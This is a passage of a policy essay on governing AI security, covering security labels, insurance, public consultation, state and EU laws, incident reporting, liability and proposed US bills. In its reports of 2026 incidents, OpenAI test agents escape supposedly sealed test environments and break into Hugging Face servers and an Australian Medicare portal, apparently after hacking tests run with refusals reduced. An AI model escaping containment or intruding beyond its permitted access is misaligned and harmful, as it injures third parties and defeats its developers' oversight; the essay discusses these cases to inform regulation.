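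The government considered a compulsory label and decided to set minimum requirements instead. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of connected products covered by the law have had to avoid universal or easily guessed passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates, which a label might have shown. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The three requirements came from the first three guidelines of Britain's voluntary code, which suggests that a voluntary code can still be useful as a draft of the law.

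### Whether labels change what people buy

A label improves security only if buyers prefer labelled products strongly enough for manufacturers to notice. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues tested this in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020). They asked roughly 3,000 people in Britain to choose between versions of connected products that differed in price, functions and whether they carried a security label. Participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label. They were generally willing to pay most for better functions, but for two of the products they valued the label as much as premium functions.

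The choices were hypothetical, and people spend more freely when the money isn't real. Emami-Naeini and colleagues addressed this in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), a study of 180 people designed so that participants did best by stating what a device was really worth to them. They were still willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. The premium was largest for storing data in a form that didn't identify the user and smallest for multi-factor authentication, mainly because people found it inconvenient.

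That last result is awkward for anyone who hopes customers will drive security improvements, because multi-factor authentication is among the protections experts recommend most. GoDaddy's failure to use it was among the FTC's main complaints. An earlier survey of 1,371 people by Emami-Naeini and colleagues similarly found that participants mostly understood which items on a label meant more risk, but that this didn't always affect their willingness to buy.

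All three studies also showed participants the label, but a shopper in a hurry may never look at it. The US scheme can't provide evidence from real sales until some products carry its label. The experiments make it likely that labels have some effect on choices, but they don't show that the effect is large enough to change how manufacturers design their products.

### What is different about AI

Apart from software updates, a camera changes little between testing and sale. Developers change AI models far more often, and a small change in training or safeguards can create a new weakness. If a developer replaced its model every four months, a three-year certificate would outlast eight replacements. A label could instead certify the company's practices, such as who can access the model's weights and how it isolates its tests, because these change more slowly, but buyers would learn less about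 how the model responds to an attack.

Buyers also can't check a security label against experience, as they can check a refrigerator's energy label against their electricity bill. The label is only as reliable as the assessor, and assessors compete for developers' business. Unless someone checks the assessors too, developers could choose a lenient one.

The most serious problem is that many of the victims aren't customers. Connected devices have the same problem. In 2016 the Mirai network of hijacked cameras and routers knocked major websites offline, and most of the owners probably noticed nothing. People in the experiments paid to protect their own data. I expect an AI label would sell fairly well if it promised private conversations, but badly if it promised that test agents would stay out of strangers' servers.

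### Business buyers, insurers and certifiers

Supporters of market solutions reasonably reply that consumers aren't the customers who matter most. A bank that runs its software through an AI model has security staff who ask detailed questions, and it can turn down a large contract. It can demand prompt notice of break-ins, an auditor's report and a higher limit on compensation. Its bargaining also helps smaller customers if the developer applies the same protections to everyone. The deception test also applies a little differently to banks, because the FTC judges a claim by what its intended audience would understand. A bank's security team would see through "industry-leading" more easily than a student would, and would have less excuse for relying on it.

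With certificates, each bank doesn't have to inspect every supplier itself. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI risks. The certificate shows that an outsider has examined the company's processes, but not what kind of attacker they would stop, and a company can hold it while being at or just below RAND's level 3. A bank may not mind, since it cares most about its own data. Business buyers are much better than consumers at checking security, but they have only slightly more reason to pay for security that protects other people.

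Insurers could help with that last problem. A liability policy pays when the insured company harms someone else, so the insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover businesses without multi-factor authentication, the measure that consumers in the experiment valued least. But this incentive covers only harm for which a court would make the developer compensate the victims, and it is still unclear when a developer owes compensation for what its agents do. Insurers can also decline the risk, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies.

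A few companies now sell insurance for AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance with regular technical tests and a security and safety standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Frequent retesting helps keep a label accurate as models change, and an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to test properly. Armilla, another start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. This cover is closer to a warranty on quality than on security. Both companies serve businesses that use AI, and neither insures the public against the theft of a frontier model.

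AI security has no established consumer label. The Cyber Trust Mark covers wireless devices, so a chatbot in a web browser can't carry it. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and a European standards body turned it into a technical specification later that year. Britain's code for connected devices went through the same steps before Parliament made part of it compulsory, but the AI code may not become compulsory.

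The online registry is probably the most useful feature to borrow from the US scheme, since a developer could update its entry each time it changed a model. An entry might give the date of the latest outside test, the assessor's name, the kind of attacker the defences are meant to stop and how soon the company will report a break-in. These details would not help a thief much, and each would be an express claim to customers, the kind the FTC can most easily enforce.

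## Consulting and informing the public

Contracts and labels work through customers, but many of the people an insecure AI system could harm have never bought one. A government can consult them as members of the public. "Public engagement" can mean any of four activities, which produce different things:

| Activity | What happens | What it can add to security policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | Officials tell people about risks, incidents and precautions | People can protect themselves and judge whether promises hold |
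| Measuring opinion | A pollster puts fixed questions to a representative sample | How many people hold a view |
| Inviting comments | Anyone who wishes can write in | Proposals and facts that officials had missed |
| Structured deliberation | A group chosen to resemble the public learns about an issue, discusses it and recommends something | What people want once they have considered the costs |

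Public consultation can't settle technical questions. Sixty randomly chosen citizens, for example, can't tell whether a test environment is sealed. But suppose engineers estimate that stricter containment would delay each new model by two months and cut the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 4% to 1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people value getting better models sooner and how much they fear a break-in, and engineers have no special authority on either.

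Informing people helps with some risks more than others. People can install updates or change a password after a breach, but they can do nothing about stolen model weights, so information about that kind of theft is useful mainly for judging companies and officials.

### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Interviews ended on 28 September, the day before the September accord, so the poll does not measure how people reacted to it.

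*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. That order is awkward for officials who cite China as the reason to avoid binding rules. However, respondents could call every goal very important, so the answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

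Many Americans distrust politicians on AI. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In January, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Yet in a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and 8% said "too much". People can want more rules and still doubt that officials will write good ones. That doubt suggests that secret government tests will reassure few of them.

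### How wording changes the answers

Several pollsters have asked about the pace of AI, including Pew Research Center in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
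| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | |

When people could say they weren't sure, 16% did, fewer gave the other two minority answers, and about the same share answered "too fast". The comparison is imperfect because the July break-ins happened between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, but it suggests that the majority view is fairly firm and that some people who answer "about right" have no real opinion.

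Small differences between polls mean little. In a poll on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later it asked a similar question, and the figures were 71% for Democrats, 66% for Republicans and 59% for independents, so the overall figure must have been lower than 71%. Probably few people had changed their minds between the two polls.

Questions that state a trade-off are more useful to a policymaker than questions about importance. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in a March 2025 survey, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules, even if that meant more AI risk. The wording still favours strict rules, because it implies that they would make AI safe and fair. The firm, which works largely for progressive clients, later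 added China to the question. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority still wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

"Slows innovation" is a vague drawback, though, and support can fall quickly when people are given a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for stricter AI security would probably fall too if the question included a price.

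Experiments that randomly give people different messages provide the clearest evidence of how wording affects opinion, and their results are mixed. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's environmental effects, which lowered their support for regulation. An older experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested several messages about an arms race. Most had little effect, but one reduced agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27%. In 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and support stayed between 58% and 61%.

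Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans want more government control of AI, but poor evidence of what they think about any particular measure. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only "broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals.

Some pollsters brief people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given incorrect information, or treated groups unfairly. Respondents learn more about the subject this way, but the pollster chooses what they learn, and a list of failures could push them towards supporting regulation even if every item is true.

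### The 2025 call for comments

In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write a national AI plan within 180 days. The White House science office invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. The plan came out on 23 July.

About 93% of the comments came from individuals, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). More than nine in ten of these were very short, negative and proposed no policy, and about 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from all the comments.

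Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the comments and corrected some of its mistakes by hand. They counted 16 submissions from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from a "civil society" group that included individuals, and discarded the other 485 as too vague or off-topic. The commenters selected themselves, so the collection can't be the "representative snapshot" of American opinion that they call it. Nearly nine in ten comments were about copyright, which would be unlikely in a representative sample.

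The plan did not mention copyright. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, compared the organisations' comments with the final text. The plan included their common requests for AI education, data centres, energy and cooperation between government and industry. It left out federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which many had also wanted, and gave top priority to a campaign against "woke AI", which few had mentioned.

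On security, IFP counted 721 recommendations. They included standards for protecting frontier laboratories, a well-funded institute for AI security and compulsory attack tests of advanced systems. Another was to give subsidised energy or export licences only to companies that met security requirements. The plan gave the government's testing centre more to do but made no test compulsory. Anthropic therefore got only part of what it had requested. According to Carvão and colleagues, the company had asked the government to keep the centre and to require tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

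This pattern is consistent with the administration using comments where they suited its existing plans. The comments may still have had some influence, since officials may have found useful details in them. Outsiders can't tell, because a request for information doesn't oblige the government to explain its choices. When a federal agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't. A short public table of the main proposals, with a reason for accepting or rejecting each, would have given commenters some of the same protection.

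### Deliberative polls and citizens' panels

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Researchers compare participants' opinions before and after, or with those of a control group that did not deliberate.

In October 2025, Stanford researchers ran a public deliberation on Colorado's AI law, described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In a simple comparison of groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. The law covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so the deliberation had little bearing on security.

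A forum the following month came closer. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Outside groups checked the briefing material for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. A security engineer could use that result because it indicates which safeguard people want and for which tasks. The companies welcomed the findings but didn't name a product they would change. Cohere's chief AI officer said the views underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas".

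Anthropic's 2023 experiment had a small but traceable effect. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* recounts how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered about 1,000 people to draft a constitution of principles for AI. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's, with little discussion. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024 the company itself chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution behind its Claude 3 models.

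European governments have organised panels themselves. Belgium sent 16,200 invitations, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, and brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in early 2024. The citizens agreed on nine key messages about AI in the European Union. Press Club Brussels noted that their worries about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects went beyond the EU's AI Act. But EU institutions had already agreed on that law in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met.

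Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of the Belgian panel and of an earlier one, in which 150 Europeans discussed virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they conclude that the panels mainly built support for existing policy. The earlier panel had to recommend how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether to develop them. Organisers showed a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without also presenting a critical view, and in the last session one participant was still asking what the metaverse was. Only one of that panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. In Belgium, organisers changed the experts for the final session because they thought participants had become too critical of AI.

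Petit and Oleart were already sceptical of such panels, and they can't show what participants would have recommended after a better briefing. The Belgian criticisms of the AI Act also show that organisers didn't fully control the outcome. Still, the choice of question and experts, and the timing, gave organisers a great deal of influence.

Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss federal technical university, wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland about a citizens' assembly on AI. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings in November 2025. The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers by weighted draw, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Survey respondents worried most about hacking and other malicious uses, with 81% very or extremely concerned.

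Participants chose the issues themselves. Their 20 proposals included an independent body to audit AI practices and a federal task force against AI-assisted cybercrime. Volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to have a university-level education, although the draw corrected for this. The organisers had an interest in the outcome. An EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and one proposal sought lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as its first example. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and there is no sign of pressure, but a host with no interest in the outcome would have been safer. No public authority had promised to respond to the proposals.

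### The case for involving the public

The argument for consulting the public on AI security depends on three premises:

1. People exposed to a risk should have a say in how much of it others may impose on them.
2. Closed talks favour the people in the room.
3. Policies last longer when the public has consented to them.

Most people accept that those exposed to a risk should have a say in it in other areas, such as where to build a chemical plant. The same principle fits AI security well, because the customers of a hacked company never agreed to take part in a developer's test. Elections, the usual answer to this concern, are a limited way to give them a say. A voter chooses between candidates on dozens of issues, and the 39% who trust neither party on AI have no obvious way to express a view about it. This is a reasonable case for asking the public, though it doesn't follow that the public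 should decide.

When seven companies signed the White House pledges in 2023, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough." She expected a wider public deliberation to raise issues that companies wouldn't voluntarily commit to, because the results could affect their business models. The September 2026 accord supports her view, since it contains no duty to report to the public, which would reduce companies' control over bad news. The comments on the AI plan suggest that opening the process to the public isn't enough either, since anyone could take part and the largest group of commenters got nothing.

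*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues that evaluators can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if laboratories hire them and define the risk thresholds. It proposes a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of laboratories and governments, to help set the pace of development. Such an assembly might be more credible than a company's auditor, but it would still need someone to inspect the models and report honestly on them.

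There is less evidence that consent makes policy last. In the best-known example, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change by a clear majority in a 2018 referendum. But the consent came from the whole electorate, and the assembly's 99 members only prepared the question. A 60-person panel unknown to the wider public would not bind the next president.

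### Objections

The objection that the public lacks expertise is correct about technical findings but weaker on everything else. The experts who built the test environments in July had no special knowledge of how much risk Hugging Face's users would accept. Organisers can reflect this distinction by asking a panel whether a developer should have to wait until outsiders have confirmed that a test is sealed, rather than whether the test is sealed.

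A more practical problem is that panels are slow. The Belgian panel took 57 days from its first session to its last, not counting recruitment, and the June 2026 executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework. No panel could have met on the day the government closed access to Fable 5. However, the steady polling on pace suggests that attitudes to risk change more slowly than models do. A government could ask people every year or two what delays, secrecy and risks they will accept, and officials could apply the answers to each new model.

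Organised interests can capture every form of consultation. In an open call for comments, a campaign can supply thousands of short messages, while companies can pay specialists to write detailed ones. Officials must choose between counting messages and weighing arguments, and both methods favour whoever is better organised. Random selection prevents companies from filling a panel with their supporters, but they can still try to influence the briefing, as the Renault film showed. Critics and industry should both see the material before participants do, and an independent body should choose the experts.

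### Deliberating on rules the public can't read

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle in AI security, and it limits what public deliberation can do. For example, a representative panel couldn't judge whether the administration's August 2026 testing framework is adequate. The framework is unpublished, so the panel wouldn't know which measures testers use, what companies must hand over or what happens when a model fails.

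The panel could still answer several questions that the framework must settle one way or another:

- How long is it acceptable to delay a useful model for testing?
- Should a serious finding stop a release, or only lead to a warning?
- How soon should the public learn about a flaw after the developer has fixed it?
- May officials brief some companies on the rules before others?

Someone with access to the text could then compare the panel's answers with it and publish the result. The United States did something similar in 2014, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members can read classified files, published detailed reports on two surveillance programmes. The reports let people debate the programmes without revealing current targets. But the board can work only if politicians tolerate it. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, which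 left it without a quorum.

Without such a check, officials could announce that a panel of citizens had endorsed the principles of AI testing, and nobody could tell whether the secret rules followed those principles. This would be a clearer case of what Petit and Oleart call citizenwashing than either of the European panels they studied, because the policies there were at least public. So a panel should first decide which parts of the framework need to stay secret, after hearing from security officials and from the groups suing for its release. Participants might well accept secrecy for the test problems but reject it for the procedure that companies follow. If the government won't agree in advance to publish a reasoned reply, people invited to take part would have good reason to refuse.

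## Binding rules and conditions on government contracts

Asking the public which risks it will accept achieves little if nobody can hold developers to the answer. Binding regulation can hold them to it by combining a duty, an authority that can check compliance, and a penalty for breaches. A law that ordered developers to report break-ins within three days would be weak if no official could inspect their logs, because a developer that stayed silent would run little risk of being caught, or if officials could inspect everything but the fine was only $500.

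### State and European laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk".

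| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Usual recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | State Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
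| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

On model weights, SB 53 mainly requires a developer to keep the promises in its own framework. A developer that promises only to keep out criminals complies with the law even if a foreign intelligence service could easily get in. The law is still better than a pledge, because the state attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its framework or lies about following it.

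The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, which is hardly clearer than the "appropriately secure environment" of the 2023 pledges. A code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Stopping those attackers roughly corresponds to RAND's level 3, which OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, have reportedly reached or nearly reached. Signing is optional, but Meta, which refused, must still show in some other way that its security is adequate under the Act.

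Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. By then, the companies in the September accord will have had auditors for a year if they hire them on schedule, so the law's main effect on them may be to stop them from dropping the auditors later.

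The American fines are small. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If skipping a $5 million security measure carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is $100,000 in California and $60 million in Europe. Based on fines alone, the developer would save money by skipping the measure in California but not in Europe. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine.

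### The Medicare breach as a test of incident reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

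| Rule | In force in June 2026? | Would it have required a report? | To whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | A California state office |
| New York and Illinois laws | No | No | |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but without fines | Perhaps, within 5 days | The AI Office in Brussels |
| Senator Warner's September bill | No, only proposed later | Perhaps, within 30 days | A board in the US Commerce Department |

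California's law fails this test because its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The definition covers a theft of weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into a health portal with minor effects probably meets none of these conditions. New York's legislature first passed a wider definition, which could include a model acting without a user's request, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

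The European code comes nearest because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It applied only if the breach was serious enough and the model was on the European market or on its way there. It might not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Even where these rules might have required a report, none would have required that it go to Australia. Ordinary data breach laws don't solve this problem, since they mostly put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. A duty to tell the victim would have helped most. It would cost very little and would let the victim fix the security hole, replace its passwords and warn the people whose records were exposed.

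The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an intrusion, so one found three months late is reported three months late, even under a 72-hour rule. Anthropic found its April incidents only when it searched its records in July. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor test runs and review the logs regularly, because a developer that never checks has nothing to report.

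Early reports are often wrong, which is a drawback of short deadlines. Three days after an intrusion, a developer may not know which systems its agent reached. The European code handles this sensibly by calling for a brief first report, followed by updates and a final report.

### Suing the developer

Victims can also sue for compensation. The plaintiffs in the California class action over the Hugging Face break-in rely on the state's computer fraud law, which lets the owner of a computer or its data sue for losses. Most offences under that law require the defendant to have acted knowingly. OpenAI's models broke in, but the company hadn't told them to. The plaintiffs will therefore have to persuade the court that an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's, or that OpenAI met the requirement by running hacking tests with the models' usual refusals reduced.

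Another California law, AB 316, helps plaintiffs a little. Since January 2026, it has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

Negligence looks like a better fit, since it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. A test environment that was supposed to be sealed and wasn't is decent evidence of that failure. But California courts generally don't compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, would probably have a stronger claim than a user whose data the intruder may never have opened.

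Liability has an advantage over regulation because nobody has to predict the accident. A legislature that had never heard of ExploitGym couldn't have written a rule about it, but a judge can decide afterwards whether OpenAI was careless. But the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and people harmed by a stolen model might never find out which developer it was stolen from. A judgment also can't recover more than a company and its insurers can pay.

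Some lawmakers want to make these suits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft for this purpose in October. Criminal law is less promising for accidents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. However, the order relies on existing offences, which generally require intent.

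### What Congress has proposed

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring reviews of frontier models. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block by objecting. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so senators never voted on the bill.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which had no number yet. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

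Warner had introduced a tougher version, the Secure A.I. Development Act, in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have had to register their models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would have paid at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Daily fines work better here than a single fine because they grow until the company complies, although $100,000 a day is only $36.5 million a year.

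The July bill also had no computing threshold. Its text, U.S. Senate (2026), covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would still apply if new training methods made a threshold of 10^26 operations irrelevant. But it would leave developers unsure whether the law covered their models, since almost any capable model could be modified to do something dangerous.

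Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of the September bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves or maximise the offering. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also objected to legislating hastily and wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws.

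Cruz's worry about unchecked officials is reasonable, as the closure of Fable 5 in June showed. But the Commerce Department did not need Warner's bill to close that model. It did so within hours under export law, without published criteria or a judge. A statute that defined when officials may block a model and let the developer appeal quickly would limit officials more than current law does. Cruz's objection is therefore a better argument for amending the bill than for rejecting it.

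Republicans have proposed binding duties too. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 a House Republican introduced a bill to make developers report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). The day after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte finished a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A day later, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*,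 2026).

The AI Security and Innovation Act does much less than these on the three parts of regulation. Writing CAISI's present work into law would strengthen a possible checker, but testing would remain voluntary, so developers would have no new duty and face no penalty. The bill probably got as far as a House committee because it is so limited.

Agreement on the goal hasn't produced a law. Warner said he had not met a senator from either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of his request that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Much of the difficulty is over what would happen to the state laws.

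### Whether federal law should replace state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by setting either a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules.

The Trump administration and much of the industry want federal AI rules that states can't exceed. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit their access to some federal funds, including broadband money, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. Schatz and several other Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect (Maui Now). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a lawsuit might. The Justice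 Department has already joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

Newer proposals offer supporters of regulation something in return for overriding state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would override certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A Senate draft from September went further on both regulation and preemption. It would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

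In mid-September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for minimum standards. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. It also asked for compulsory independent audits and for standards written by the government rather than the companies.

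The White House argues that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage innovation. This argument is weak so far for frontier security, because the main state laws are similar. A company can write one framework for all of them and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Conflict is more likely over laws like Colorado's, which covers decisions about jobs and housing in many kinds of business.

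A better argument for federal law is that state offices are poorly suited to receive reports about foreign spies or escaped AI agents. California's Office of Emergency Services can't ask the NSA who was behind an intrusion. One federal office could receive every report and pass it to the states, and SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. A federal minimum standard with a single reporting channel would remove most of the duplication without weakening any state law. Three years without state rules would be a long time in this industry if the federal standard turned out to be weak.

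### What developers should have to disclose

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that the government start by getting information from companies about AI capabilities. It thinks comprehensive legislation may be years away and that officials can't respond to capabilities they don't know about. It argues that Congress may have to require disclosure if companies won't disclose enough voluntarily.

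CSET divides the information by how sensitive it is. Three kinds should be public: the document a company uses to define how its models should behave, enough evidence to judge how it manages risks, and who has access to dangerous capabilities such as hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents of the first kind, which suggests that disclosure doesn't ruin a business. Companies may need to report new capabilities and harmful incidents first to a government body such as CAISI, which would pass the reports to an agency able to act. CSET sees strong reasons to publish much of this information too, since excessive secrecy could cause misunderstanding between countries.

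This proposal would have given a US official the facts of the Medicare breach, and the official might have called the Australian government. It would work less well for protecting model weights. A company could publish a thorough account of its risk management and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Publishing enough detail to prove that it could keep one out would help thieves.

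Disclosure rules also depend on employees, who know when a company's published account is false. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but many dangerous things an AI developer might do are legal. CSET therefore wants staff to have a secure line to the government when their company breaks its stated commitments or endangers national security. It also wants them protected from retaliation and perhaps compensated for damage to their careers.

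California has done part of this with SB 53, which protects employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. But its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains ordinary servers and notices that the model weights are exposed may not qualify.

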